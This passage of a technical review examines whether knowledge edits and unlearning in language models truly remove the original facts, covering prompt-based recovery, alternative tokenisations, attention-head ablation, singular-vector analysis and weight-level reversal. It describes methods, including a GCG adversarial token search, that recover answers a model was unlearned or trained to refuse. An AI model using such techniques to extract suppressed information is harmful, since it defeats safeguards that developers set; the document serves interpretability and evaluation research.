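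- It couldn't answer this kind of question before the edit either. On the MQuAKE questions above, unedited GPT-J gave the correct old answer less than half the time.

The usual score can't separate these cases because it counts only new answers. For example, Cao and colleagues scored 120 RippleEdits cases. In some, the edited fact comes first, and in others, the question identifies the edited subject only indirectly. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 22% on the first kind and 0% on the second. The edit never spread to the second kind of question, but the 0% doesn't show whether the model gave the original answer to any of them.

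Questions whose last step is recalling the edited fact are more useful for finding the original fact. If the edited model completes "The first woman to win a Nobel Prize discovered" with "radium", it has produced the original answer itself from a prompt that doesn't contain it. An answer of "88" to the question about atomic number is weaker evidence because the model may have reached it without using the edited fact.

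### Reaching the original answer by inference

A model can also work out the original answer from facts the edit did not change. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tested this with chains of linked questions, using the answer to each one as the premise of the next. Its main example changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The edited model may say "Ilvermorny" when asked directly, but it still puts him in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, so a few simple questions lead back to the original answer.

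The chains were built by asking the unedited model to reason step by step about a fact, extracting the related facts it mentioned, and having people remove errors and fill gaps. The benchmark has 1,406 samples, with chains of up to five steps. In a case study of AlphaEdit, the original fact could still be reached indirectly in more than 80% of the samples.

That is a serious problem for anyone who wants an edit to keep information secret, since a user can get the answer however the model stores it. But it is weak evidence about whether the edit erased the original association, because the model might have lost that association completely and still deduce Hogwarts from Gryffindor.

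*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that reason before they answer. Reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact that it can't produce directly, or it can combine other facts into an answer that the model never stored. Only the first should require the model to hold the target fact. Reasoning can also produce more correct answers just by exploring more possibilities. An auditor who lets an edited model reason, or samples many answers, should therefore read the steps and check whether "radium" follows from other facts or appears without support. Even then, the written steps may not match what happened inside the model.

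### Unusual tokenisations

The tests so far change the words of the prompt. A test can also keep the text the same and change how it is divided into tokens. A tokeniser normally divides a text in one standard way, but the same characters can often be divided in other ways. Editing methods compute their changes from the standard division, so a different one can change the edit strength.

Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, found that 38.6% of the alternative tokenisations they tried brought back the model's original response. They tested five models, six datasets and six editing and unlearning techniques. The figure is a share of tokenisations, not of facts, so it doesn't mean that 38.6% of edits failed. A single fact can have many alternative tokenisations, and one that works may be enough to expose it.

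The text is the same as before, so it adds no hints or reasoning steps. If "radium" returns in this test, it must come from something in the model, which makes this the cleanest of the prompt tests. Like any change of prompt, it doesn't show where the fact is stored, and the answer could still be a guess from Curie's other associations. The test requires control over the model's input tokens, which users have with openly released weights but usually not with a hosted service.

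### Comparing the edited and unedited models

All of these tests need a baseline. For each test, the auditor first runs every prompt on the unedited model and keeps the prompts that produce the original answer. The auditor then runs only those prompts on the edited model, with the same decoding settings, and counts how many still produce the original answer. Without the baseline, prompts that the unedited model already failed to answer with the original fact would count as successful removals.

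Comparing the edited model with the unedited one can't rule out every other explanation, because the unedited model still has the fact. If it answers "radium" when given Curie's biography, that could be recall, a guess from the context, or both. Each kind of prompt therefore needs a second control that removes the explanation being tested.

| Prompt | Another reason for "radium" | Control |
|---|---|---|
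| Prefix that names radium | Copying | Name another element in the prefix |
| Biography without the word "radium" | A guess from the context | Replace Curie with an invented person |
| Expression of doubt | A habit of yielding to the user | Challenge the unedited model's answer |
| Multi-hop question | A memorised link to the final answer | Ask the unedited model each step separately, and prefer questions that end with the edited fact |
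| Chain of questions | Deduction from other facts | Supply the same premises about an invented person |
| Unusual tokenisation | A guess from the subject's name | Ask about similar subjects with the same kinds of token split |

If "radium" returns much more often than in the relevant control, the model probably still holds something specific to Curie and radium. Prompts alone may not show whether it holds the fact that Curie discovered radium, and they can't distinguish competition from suppression.

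A failure to bring radium back is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues also tested IKE, which puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt without changing any weights. The original fact is certainly still in the model, yet with Wikipedia context it appeared in only 8.2% of outputs, compared with 26.3% for ROME. Cao and colleagues' method, MEGA, also leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's internal vectors as it runs. With MEGA, LLaMA2-7B kept its new answers in 100% of challenges that left out the original answer and 97% of those that named it. Neither IKE nor MEGA removes anything from the model, but an auditor who saw only these scores might conclude that they had removed more than ROME.

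## Finding attention heads that carry the original answer

An auditor with access to the weights can examine the edited model's internal computations as it answers "radium". Xie and colleagues did this with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models (7B and 14B), each edited with ROME or MEMIT. Their procedure searches first across layers, then attention heads, then directions inside a head. It produces a short list of heads that write the original answer at the last token.

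These heads could be extraction heads that still retrieve the original fact. But every prefix that brought back the original answer also contained it, so the heads could instead be copying it from the prompt. The cases were also chosen because the model had reverted to the original answer, so the results are evidence about how reversion happens, not how often.

### Finding the layers where the original answer takes over

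Xie and colleagues first ran the edited model on two prompts. The plain prompt, "Marie Curie discovered", leads to "krypton". The same prompt after a prefix such as "Did Marie Curie discover radium?" leads to "radium". They saved the residual-stream vectors from both runs, then repeated the plain run, replacing one token's vector at one layer with its counterpart from the prefixed run. If the probability of "radium" rises, the new vector carries something that helps "radium" or weakens "krypton".

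They tried this at two tokens. At "Curie", the last token of the subject, the swap mattered mainly in early layers, where it made the new answer much less likely. At the last token of the prompt, it mattered mainly in later layers, and the original answer overtook the new one only in those swaps. A late enough swap at the last token of the prompt is bound to work, because after the final layer the output depends only on that token's vector. The useful result is therefore the depth at which the original answer appears there.

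The effect at "Curie" is what the edit formula predicts if the prefix lowers the edit strength. Logit lens readings at this token are consistent with this, since the new answer, krypton, was less probable with the prefix than without it in roughly layers 5 to 15 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The original answer, radium, still ranked below krypton in the early layers, so the prefix seems to weaken krypton at the subject without strengthening radium much. Attention heads could still retrieve radium, though, because Geva and colleagues found that they can extract an answer that ranks low at the subject.

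Xie and colleagues then looked for the part of the later layers that adds radium at the last token. They applied the logit lens to the input and output of each MLP and each attention output matrix. The original answer was always less probable in an MLP's output than in its input, but it was more probable in the output for a few late attention layers, including layer 27 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct (counting from 0). When they set the output of such attention layers to zero in the prefixed run and repeated the swap at the last token, the original answer no longer overtook the new one.

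### Scoring and ablating heads

An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the logit lens also works on a single head. Xie and colleagues scored each head by the probability of the original answer in its output at the last token. A score of 0.1 means that the head's output alone gives radium a probability of 10%, which is high for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

They set every head that scored above 0.1 to zero and reran the prefixed prompts. The table shows the average probabilities of the two answers before and after.

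| Model | Method | Original answer, before | Original answer, after | New answer, before | New answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | ROME | 57.2% | 35.6% | 16.5% | 20.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 56.9% | 37.4% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ROME | 57.8% | 36.5% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 57.5% | 32.4% | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | ROME | 55.7% | 40.0% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
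| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MEMIT | 55.0% | 37.3% | 13.8% | 22.2% |

The ablation lowered the probability of the original answer by 16 to 25 percentage points, but on average the original answer remained more likely than the new one in every row. Some of the remaining support must come from other components. Later layers may also have compensated for part of the loss, an effect McGrath and colleagues found in an unedited model.

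Most of the lost probability went to words other than krypton. For ROME on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the original answer lost 21.6 points and the new answer gained 4.2. The new answer gained more than half of what the original lost only for MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. So these heads help produce the reversion, but removing them mostly doesn't restore the edit.

Xie and colleagues reported no comparison with ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers, so it is hard to judge how large these effects are. Removing the listed heads should make the original answer less likely, since they were selected for writing it. But removing any group of late heads might also disrupt the model and lower the probability of whichever answer was leading. The rise in the new answer suggests that disruption doesn't fully explain the original answer's fall, but a random-head comparison would show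 how much of the fall it accounts for.

### Singular vectors inside a head

To see how a head writes "radium", Xie and colleagues took apart its output matrix W by singular value decomposition. This rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. If x is the vector the head passes to its output matrix, the head writes

z = Wx = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + …, where λᵢ = σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)

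The output directions u are the left singular vectors, and each head in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct has 128 of them. They depend only on the weights, but the prompt determines how much of each one the head writes.

They set one λ at a time to zero and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell in the head's output. They kept the 5% of vectors with the largest effect, about six per head, and added up only those parts of the output. Then they checked whether the original answer was among the five highest-ranked tokens, and did the same for the new answer. These are the results for the six heads they reported for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after ROME edits:

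| Head | Original answer in the top five | New answer in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| L23H27 | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| L24H3 | 50.8% | 6.1% |
| L27H20 | 64.4% | 4.6% |
| L30H29 | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| L31H6 | 62.9% | 2.3% |
| L31H7 | 62.9% | 2.3% |

After MEMIT edits, head 20 in layer 27 (L27H20) had lower rates, at 36.4% for the original answer and 1.8% for the new one. No head in the Qwen models exceeded 37.5% for the original answer at this setting.

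The method produces part of the gap between the two columns. It selects vectors for their effect on radium, so their sum should favour radium over krypton. A fairer comparison would select another set of vectors for their effect on krypton and check how often those produce krypton.

Removing the selected vectors while the model runs gives better evidence that they matter. For ROME on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, removing the top 5% lowered the original answer from 61.4% to 52.8%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 48.6%. The new answer rose from 16.1% to 20.5% and then 22.7%. Across all three models and both editing methods, removing the top 10% lowered the original answer by 8 to 13 points.

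Xie and colleagues' results support the claim that the head uses these vectors when it writes "radium". This is weaker than their conclusion that the vectors encode the original knowledge. A head that copies words from the prompt would also need vectors that produce "radium" to copy that word, and nothing in the decomposition connects radium to Marie Curie.

### The same analysis after unlearning

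Xie and colleagues repeated the analysis on models after *unlearning*, which aims to make a model forget information instead of replacing it. They took 50 targets from the RWKU benchmark and trained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct on each by gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make chosen text less likely. They kept the questions that the model then refused to answer. For each one, they used an automated search called GCG to find a string of extra tokens that made the model give the original answer. This left 50 questions about 26 targets.

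Some late heads again wrote the original answer, though the threshold was only 0.02 this time. Removing the top 5% of their singular vectors lowered the original answer's probability from 54.0% to 35.1%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 29.0%.

The extra tokens came from a search rather than from a text about the answer, so copying is a less obvious explanation here. But the search may have picked tokens that spell out part of the answer, and it optimised the string to produce that particular answer. An auditor could run the same search for a wrong answer. If it succeeds as often, recovering the original answer is weak evidence that the model remembers it. Keeping only questions that the model refused also favours cases where the fact survived, since a model can learn to refuse without forgetting anything.

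### Copying or retrieval

A head may write "radium" because it copies the word from the prefix, or because it reads "Curie" and retrieves the fact. Its score is the same in both cases, since the score measures only what the head writes. Ablation can't distinguish the two cases either, because removing a copying head also makes "radium" less likely.

The swap at "Curie" offers some evidence for copying. It replaced the plain run's subject vector with the one from the prefixed run, where the edit was weaker, but the plain prompt still didn't contain "radium". If later heads could easily retrieve radium from that vector, the original answer should have overtaken the new one, and on average it didn't. However, the swap changed only one token, and the vector at the last token, which helps determine where the heads attend, still came from the plain run.

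In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model answers from its stored knowledge or from a prompt that contradicts it. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital of France, using only countries whose capitals the models could already name. Using gradients, they estimated how much each head mattered for answering "Paris" and for answering "Rome". They called the top 5% for the remembered answer *memory heads* and the top 5% for the answer in the prompt *context heads*. The two groups differed clearly in which answer they wrote at the last token.

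Jin and colleagues could also make a model favour either its remembered answer or the prompt by turning off attention heads. On questions about capitals, turning off heads that worked against the remembered answer raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models. Turning off heads that worked against the prompt raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

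Another of their experiments is closer to the prefixes that name radium. When they gave GPT-2 XL a prompt containing both the true capital and a false one, it output the true one 97.6% of the time. They then blocked attention to different parts of the prompt and found that the model was copying the capital from the prompt and had stopped extracting it from the country's name. A model can therefore copy a fact that it also holds. The heads that write "radium" after a prefix that names it may only be copying, even if the edited model still holds the original fact, so finding that they copy wouldn't show that the edit had erased the fact.

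The position a head attends to also matters. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the prompts stated a false fact and then began the same sentence again, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the false answer, here "Google", in 96% of cases. The heads with the strongest effects all attended to the false answer, including two that favoured the true answer, "Apple". Those two lowered the false answer's score without raising the true answer's. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%.

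A head can therefore favour the remembered answer without retrieving it. The scores that Xie and colleagues used largely exclude such heads, since a head that only made krypton less likely would give radium little probability in its own output. But the scores don't show whether a head read "radium" or "Curie".

A replication on a newer model gives a more direct reason to suspect copying. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of prompt on an unedited Llama 3.1 8B. Only one head, L27H20, strongly favoured the false answer named in the prompt, and it was apparently copying on these prompts. The head in the same position has the highest rate in the singular-vector table. The two heads that contributed most to the true answer, L28H15 and L31H14, are not in that table.

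The match may be a coincidence because these are different releases of the model, and heads with the same number may do different things in each. Each release has 1,024 heads, so a randomly chosen head has about a 0.6% chance of being among the six in the table, or about 2% if chosen from the last ten layers. The head was also far from the only route for copying. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned it off, the share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22%.

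The prompts themselves may also supply the answer. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts that Ortu and colleagues used were about vehicles or computers, and most of these asked which company made a product with the company's name in it, such as "Honda Aviator". The prompts came from CounterFact, as did many of those that Xie and colleagues used. A head that writes "Honda" after reading "Honda Aviator" may be copying, even if nothing comes before the question. An auditor should leave such subjects out of any test of whether the model retrieves a fact.

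### Controls that could settle it

To tell copying from retrieval, the auditor needs prompts on which the two lead to different answers. One option is to reuse the prefix that names thallium instead of radium, and this time score each head for both words. A head that copies should write "thallium", while one that retrieves the original fact should still write "radium". If a head does both, the two scores show how much it does of each.

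The new prefix may also change the edit strength. If the edit is stronger with "thallium" than with "radium", that alone could make a retrieving head inactive. The auditor can calculate a(k) for both prefixes and compare cases where the values are similar.

The auditor can also ablate the suspected heads on prompts that don't name the original answer, such as a biography with "radium" deleted, a multi-hop question that ends with the edited fact, or a prompt with unusual tokenisation. The auditor keeps only the prompts to which the edited model still answers "radium", then ablates random heads from the same layers for comparison. If ablating the suspected heads lowers the model's score for "radium" much more than ablating random ones, the suspected heads help produce the answer when the prompt doesn't contain it. The auditor still needs the controls for guessing from context.

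If the ablation has no effect on these prompts, other heads may be retrieving the fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which memory heads and context heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. The auditor should therefore score all the heads again on the new prompts instead of relying on the list from the prefixed prompts.

A third test removes only the named answer from the prompt. To measure what a head took from the prompt, Jin and colleagues replaced the false capital with a placeholder token and recorded each head's output. They then replaced one head's output in the normal run with its output from this run and measured how the model's preference changed. For an edited model, the prefix would become "Did Marie Curie discover [placeholder]?" If using a head's output from this version removes the head's support for radium,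 the head probably depended on the word in the prefix.

The placeholder keeps the word "radium" out of the model. Blocking the head from reading "radium" in the prefix may not be enough, because the prefix comes before the subject and an earlier layer may already have copied information about the word into the vector at "Curie". A head that reads only from "Curie" could then pick up that information and appear to be retrieving the fact.

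A prompt about an invented person provides a baseline for copying. The model has no stored fact to retrieve when it completes "Did Alma Terrin discover radium? Alma Terrin discovered". If a head writes "radium" as strongly here as it does in the same prompt about Marie Curie, copying is enough to explain its score.

| Test of a head | If it copies | If it retrieves the original fact |
|---|---|---|
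| Name thallium in the prefix | Writes "thallium" | Still writes "radium" |
| Ablate it on prompts without "radium" | Little effect on radium | Radium becomes less likely |
| Use its output from a prompt with a placeholder | Support for radium disappears | Much of the support remains |
| Replace Curie with an invented person | Still writes "radium" | Support for radium disappears |

The auditor can also measure how often a head copies in general. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes a *retrieval score*, measured by hiding an answer in a long text and asking the model for it. A head counts as copying a token if, while the model generates that token, the head's strongest attention is on the same token in the hidden answer. The score is the fraction of the answer's tokens that the head copies. It measures copying from the prompt, not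 retrieval from memory. A high score for L27H20 would make it more likely that the head was copying in a particular case, but wouldn't prove it. The score also misses heads that pick up a word's meaning without attending most strongly to the word itself.

If some heads pass these tests as retrievers, strict erasure is false. The auditor would then score the same heads on the plain prompt to tell competition from suppression. Xie and colleagues reported head scores for the prefixed prompts, so those scores can't distinguish the two.

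### Attribution on the edited prompt

Cao and colleagues studied what happens without a prefix in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. They used *attribution*, which divides a prediction among the components that contributed to it. For an answer y, the contribution of an attention or MLP layer is

C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

where h is the residual stream at the last token before the layer's output, c is that output, and the model's output layer supplies the probabilities. They calculated C for both answers before and after the edit and took the difference. For each editing method, they averaged this over about 50 successful edits, and did the same for about 50 failed ones. The methods were ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE. All except IKE ran on prompts with nothing added.

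In both models, attention layers from the middle of the network onwards contributed most of the additional support for the new answer. MLP layers contributed almost none in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B. Attention and MLP layers together reduced support for the original answer, mainly in the middle layers.

But a layer can get a negative contribution for radium, the original answer, without lowering radium's logit, if it raises the logit of krypton, the new answer. Suppose radium and krypton each have a probability of one third, all other words share the rest, and an attention layer adds 4 to krypton's logit and changes nothing else. Because probabilities have to sum to one, radium's probability falls to 1.8%, and the layer's contribution to radium is −2.9.

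That can't easily explain the MLP result in GPT-2 XL, where MLP layers hardly promoted the new answer but still helped lower the original. These layers probably raise radium's logit less than they did before the edit, or even lower it. Comparing raw logits, each measured against the vocabulary average, would show this more clearly than log-probabilities do.

These results weakly favour suppression over the other two accounts. Under pure competition, the later layers would support radium as much as before and krypton more, so a loss of support for radium from MLP layers counts against that account. But erasure would produce the same loss. Some competition could still be present too, because Cao and colleagues reported how much the contributions changed, not how much support for radium was left. The MLP result is also slightly in tension with Holmov and colleagues' finding that later MLPs follow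 broadly similar paths for edited and original facts, though the two groups used different measures.

Attribution also can't establish causes. Cao and colleagues describe their procedure as purely observational, since it measures each output's direct effect on the prediction without removing anything. It can miss a component that acts through later ones. For example, the edited MLP acts at "Curie", so a measurement at the last token assigns it no direct effect, even though the whole edit depends on it. The procedure can also assign a large effect to a layer that the model could do without because others would compensate. Comparing with failed edits doesn't solve this, because something must have given krypton more support whenever an edit succeeds, and the comparison can only show where that support appears.

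In experiments with MEGA, adjusting the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL made the model give the new answer in 98% of cases, while the same adjustment to MLP outputs worked in only 3%. So attention outputs at this depth can carry a new answer to the end of the prompt. But MEGA doesn't edit the weights, and a ROME edit might produce the same answer through a different mechanism.

In a direct test, the auditor would run a ROME-edited model on the plain prompt, replace the output of each later attention layer in turn with that layer's output on an unrelated prompt, and measure the logits of both answers. If krypton's logit falls sharply, the edit depends on that layer. If radium's logit also rises, the layer was suppressing the original answer as well.

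## Reversing the edit by altering the edited weights

Prompting a model or ablating its heads leaves the edit in place. An auditor who has the weights can also try to remove the edit and check whether the model answers "radium" again. Here *reversal* means restoring the original answer by changing the edited weights, and *recovery* means restoring it by changing only the input.

Copying the old weights back would restore the answer "radium" even if the edited model had lost all information about it. A reversal is therefore evidence of what the edited model retained only if the method adds no information about radium from outside. The methods below differ in how well they meet this condition.

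### Dropping the largest singular components

Youssef and colleagues used only the edited model, without the old weights or any description of the edit. They applied singular value decomposition, which Xie and colleagues used on attention heads, to the edited MLP matrix:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

As before, each u is an output direction and each v is an input direction (not the edit's new value v*), and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. Youssef and colleagues deleted the first k terms and put the rest back into the model. They expected this to reverse the edit because an edit has to write its new answer very strongly, so the edit should show up in the strongest terms.

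They tested 310 successful ROME edits, ten for each of 31 CounterFact relations, and deleted up to 15 terms. The table shows how often the model's next token matched the unedited model's.

| Model | Match, one term deleted | Best match | Terms deleted for best match | New answer remains at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
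| LLaMA3-8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |

Deleting one term reversed most edits in GPT-2 XL but hardly any in LLaMA3-8B, probably because the first term resembles the edit much more closely in GPT-2 XL. The average cosine similarity between the output directions of the first term and the ROME update was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL, 0.77 in GPT-J and 0.20 in LLaMA3-8B, where the edit was spread over several terms.

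The rest of the model's predictions also moved back towards the original. Youssef and colleagues measured this with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. With 15 terms deleted, the average divergence from the unedited model fell from 6.04 to 0.01 in GPT-2 XL and from 8.99 to 1.53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

However, a match with the unedited model doesn't always mean that a fact has returned. GPT-2 XL completed "The Evaporators was created in the country of" with "the same name" before its edit and again after the reversal. This counts as a success, though neither output names a country. LLaMA3-8B originally continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets" and after the reversal with "for the New York Jets", which also counts because the first token is the same. An auditor should test only prompts that the unedited model completes correctly, and compare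 whole answers.

Other editing methods were harder to reverse. For single MEMIT edits, the best match was 55% in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral-7B. AlphaEdit required deleting far more terms from each edited matrix. Deleting 475 of 1,600 terms in GPT-2 XL gave a match of 81%, and deleting 2,162 of 4,096 in LLaMA3-8B gave 64%. Youssef and colleagues think AlphaEdit's restriction on the weight change makes the edit less prominent in the strongest terms.

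Deleting more than half the terms from five matrices removes much more than an edit. If LLaMA3-8B still gives its original next token 64% of the time, many of those tokens probably didn't depend on the deleted terms. The natural baseline is the unedited model after the same deletion. Youssef and colleagues made a similar comparison on unrelated text, but deleted at most 15 terms.

### Why the algebra predicts a reversal

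The ROME formula explains why this works so well in GPT-2 XL. We can write the edited matrix as

W′ = W + g dᵀ

where g = v* − Wk* is the change that the edit writes, and dᵀk is the edit strength a(k). Deleting the first singular term removes everything the matrix writes along u₁, whatever key it receives. If u₁ points exactly along g, this gives

(I − u₁u₁ᵀ)W′ = (I − u₁u₁ᵀ)W

where I leaves a vector unchanged and u₁u₁ᵀ picks out the part of it along u₁. The edit disappears because g lies entirely along u₁. What remains is the old matrix with one of its 1,600 output directions missing. At Curie's key, the layer again writes its old value, except for whatever part of that value lay along u₁. A real match is never exact, so a little of the edit may survive.

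So if the unedited model answered "radium" and the edit dominates the first term, we should expect removing that term to bring back "radium", wherever the fact is stored. The old matrix could supply that answer, or attention heads and later MLPs could supply it once the strong signal for "krypton" is gone.

The result still counts against strict erasure. The procedure contains no information about radium, so if the answer returns much more often than guessing from Curie's other associations would produce, it must come from weights in the edited model. One place it could have been is the new value, v* = Wk* + g, which includes the old value Wk* as a term, though the model can answer "krypton" without separating the two.

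Like restoring the old weights, this kind of reversal can't distinguish competition from suppression, so the auditor still has to measure support for radium while the edit is in place.

An auditor can make a simpler change to the weights to help locate the fact, by setting the whole edited matrix to zero. A ROME edit changes only this matrix, so zeroing it in both the edited and original models makes them identical. If the resulting model still answers "radium", the rest of the network can supply the fact without the matrix. If it doesn't, the fact may have depended on the matrix, or zeroing it may have disrupted the model in other ways. Replacing the layer's output with its average over many prompts would reduce the disruption.

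### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting whole terms removes useful edits along with unwanted ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse only chosen edits. Their method needs the subject and relation of each chosen edit, but not the original answer or the old weights. It has four steps:

1. Decompose the edited matrix and select its strongest terms, 256 in GPT-2 XL and 512 in larger models.
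2. Build a reference model by deleting all of these terms, which reverses most edits at once.
3. In a second copy, multiply each entry of the selected u and v vectors by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1, then rescale each vector to its old length.
4. Adjust the gates until the model's predictions for the chosen facts resemble the reference model's.

The training loss is

L = λ₁ · KL(reference, reversed) + λ₂ · (change at other tokens)

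The first part compares next-token predictions on rewordings of the chosen facts. The second discourages changes to the layer's output at any token except the subject's last, where an edit acts. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two.

Jiang and colleagues made 100 ROME edits to each model, using facts from CounterFact, and reversed 50 of them. They compared the gates with the reference model and with *re-editing*, which uses AlphaEdit to write the reference model's predictions back as new edits. In each cell below, the first number is how often the model matched the edited model on the 50 edits to keep, and the second is how often it matched the unedited model on the 50 to reverse.

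| Model | Before reversal | Reference model | Re-editing | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100% / 21% | 21% / 95% | 85% / 85% | 74% / 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% / 31% | 31% / 84% | 94% / 81% | 90% / 84% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 100% / 28% | 31% / 79% | 91% / 76% | 84% / 76% |

The gates reversed about as many edits as the reference model while keeping most of the other edits. Re-editing kept even more on CounterFact but did worse on zsRE, where it kept 47% of the remaining edits to GPT-2 XL, compared with 77% for the gates. Without the penalty on other tokens, the gates kept only 23% of the remaining edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact.

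The method also worked on prompts that were not used to train the gates. On the original editing prompts for CounterFact, the edited Mistral model's KL divergence from the unedited model was 7.21 before the reversal and 1.42 after. Edits spread over several layers were harder to separate. With MEMIT edits to LLaMA3-8B, the gates reversed 59% of the chosen edits and kept 55% of the others.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that different edits occupy partly separate entries of the strongest terms, at least when there are only about a hundred edits. This does not show where the original facts are.

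Success at reversing an edit this way is also weak evidence that the original fact survived. This is clearest for re-editing, which writes the wanted answer into the model, but training the gates also pushes the model towards a chosen set of predictions. The reference model's match of 79% to 95% is better evidence, since nobody trained that model towards any answer. All the information used to train the gates came from the edited weights, but the final score doesn't show whether the gates uncovered an old association or built a new one.

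### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues asked whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They trained a *mask*, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix, and multiplied the two entry by entry, which removes the weights matched with zeros and keeps the rest. If a single mask could reverse edits to many different facts, those edits must have something in common.

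For ROME, they used 3,000 facts from ten CounterFact relations and made a separate edited model for each. During training, the same mask had to work on all 3,000 edited matrices. They adjusted it to reduce the loss

L = β · KL + max(0, S − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − [log P(o) − log P(o*)])

Each part has its own purpose:

- KL is the divergence between the predictions of the unedited model and the masked one. It keeps the masked model's general behaviour close to the original. β is a constant weight.
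- S is the fraction of weights that the mask removes. It adds to the loss only when it exceeds 10%.
- The last part compares the original answer o with the new answer o*. It drops to zero once o is about 20 times as likely as o*, since e³ ≈ 20.

Gradient descent can't train a strict choice between one and zero, so the entries took values in between during training. Holmov and colleagues then rounded each entry to one or zero.

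They then applied the mask, without further training, to 1,700 edits it had not been trained on. MEMIT changes several layers, so for this method they edited 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on only the last edited layer, and tested it on another 1,000 facts. The next table shows the results on unseen edits.

| Method and model | Weights removed from the masked layer | P(o) > P(o*) | Top token matches the unedited model |
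|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the edited models scored close to zero on both measures in most cases. GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT scored highest, at 7.2% and 14.4%.

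The results on unseen edits matter most because the mask was trained using the unedited model and the original answers, so it could have learned those answers for the training facts. It had no such information about the subjects in the test edits. If it restores "radium" for a Marie Curie edit that was not in its training data, the link between Curie and radium must come from the edited model.

But the mask could have learned which answers are common. The training and test facts share the same ten relations, and the 3,000 training facts have only 236 different original answers, while the test facts have 204. Holmov and colleagues don't report how many of those 204 also appear in training, but the overlap is probably large. A mask that made frequent answers more likely would score well on such a test without restoring anything about a particular subject.

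They also tested the ROME masks on 1,000 edits from ten other relations. The original answer ranked above the new one in 77% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% for LLaMA-3.2. The drop for GPT-2 XL was small, so its mask probably does not depend heavily on the training relations. Such dependence is more plausible for LLaMA-3.2, which dropped by 20 percentage points. Some answers from training may also recur in this test, because "French" can be either someone's mother tongue or the language of a film. Splitting the data so that no test answer appears in training would show whether this recurrence affects the results.

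### What the reversal score counts

The main measure requires only that o be more likely than o*, so, like Xie and colleagues' OP, it can count cases in which the model answers with neither o nor o*.

Holmov and colleagues also don't report the unedited model's score, which is needed for comparison because an unedited model doesn't always prefer the true answer. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that unedited GPT-J preferred the original answer about 79% of the time on 1,683 facts from CounterFact and a similar dataset. If GPT-2 XL is similar, a score of 82% may be a complete reversal. A score well above the unedited model's would suggest that the mask favours original answers instead of restoring the model's old preferences.

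The LLaMA-3.2 results are particularly hard to interpret. Even in the unedited model, the average probability of the original answer was only about 0.00002. After a ROME edit, the new answer averaged about 0.0002, although the edit changed the model's top token in more than 99% of cases. The edited model must usually be putting most of its probability on tokens other than the ones scored. One possible cause is a mismatch in tokenisation, such as scoring "krypton" without the space that normally comes before it. Whatever the cause, comparing two such small probabilities is weak evidence of which fact the model would state.

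Matching the unedited model's top token is a better measure because it doesn't depend on those probabilities. But as with the singular components, that token may not be the original answer. In GPT-2 XL, the original answer had an average probability of 4.5% before any edit, so in many cases it probably wasn't the top token.

### What the mask removes

Each edited weight is the old weight plus the edit's change, so a zero in the mask removes both. Removing the old weight w is the same as adding −w, so the mask removes the edit but also makes a new change to the layer.

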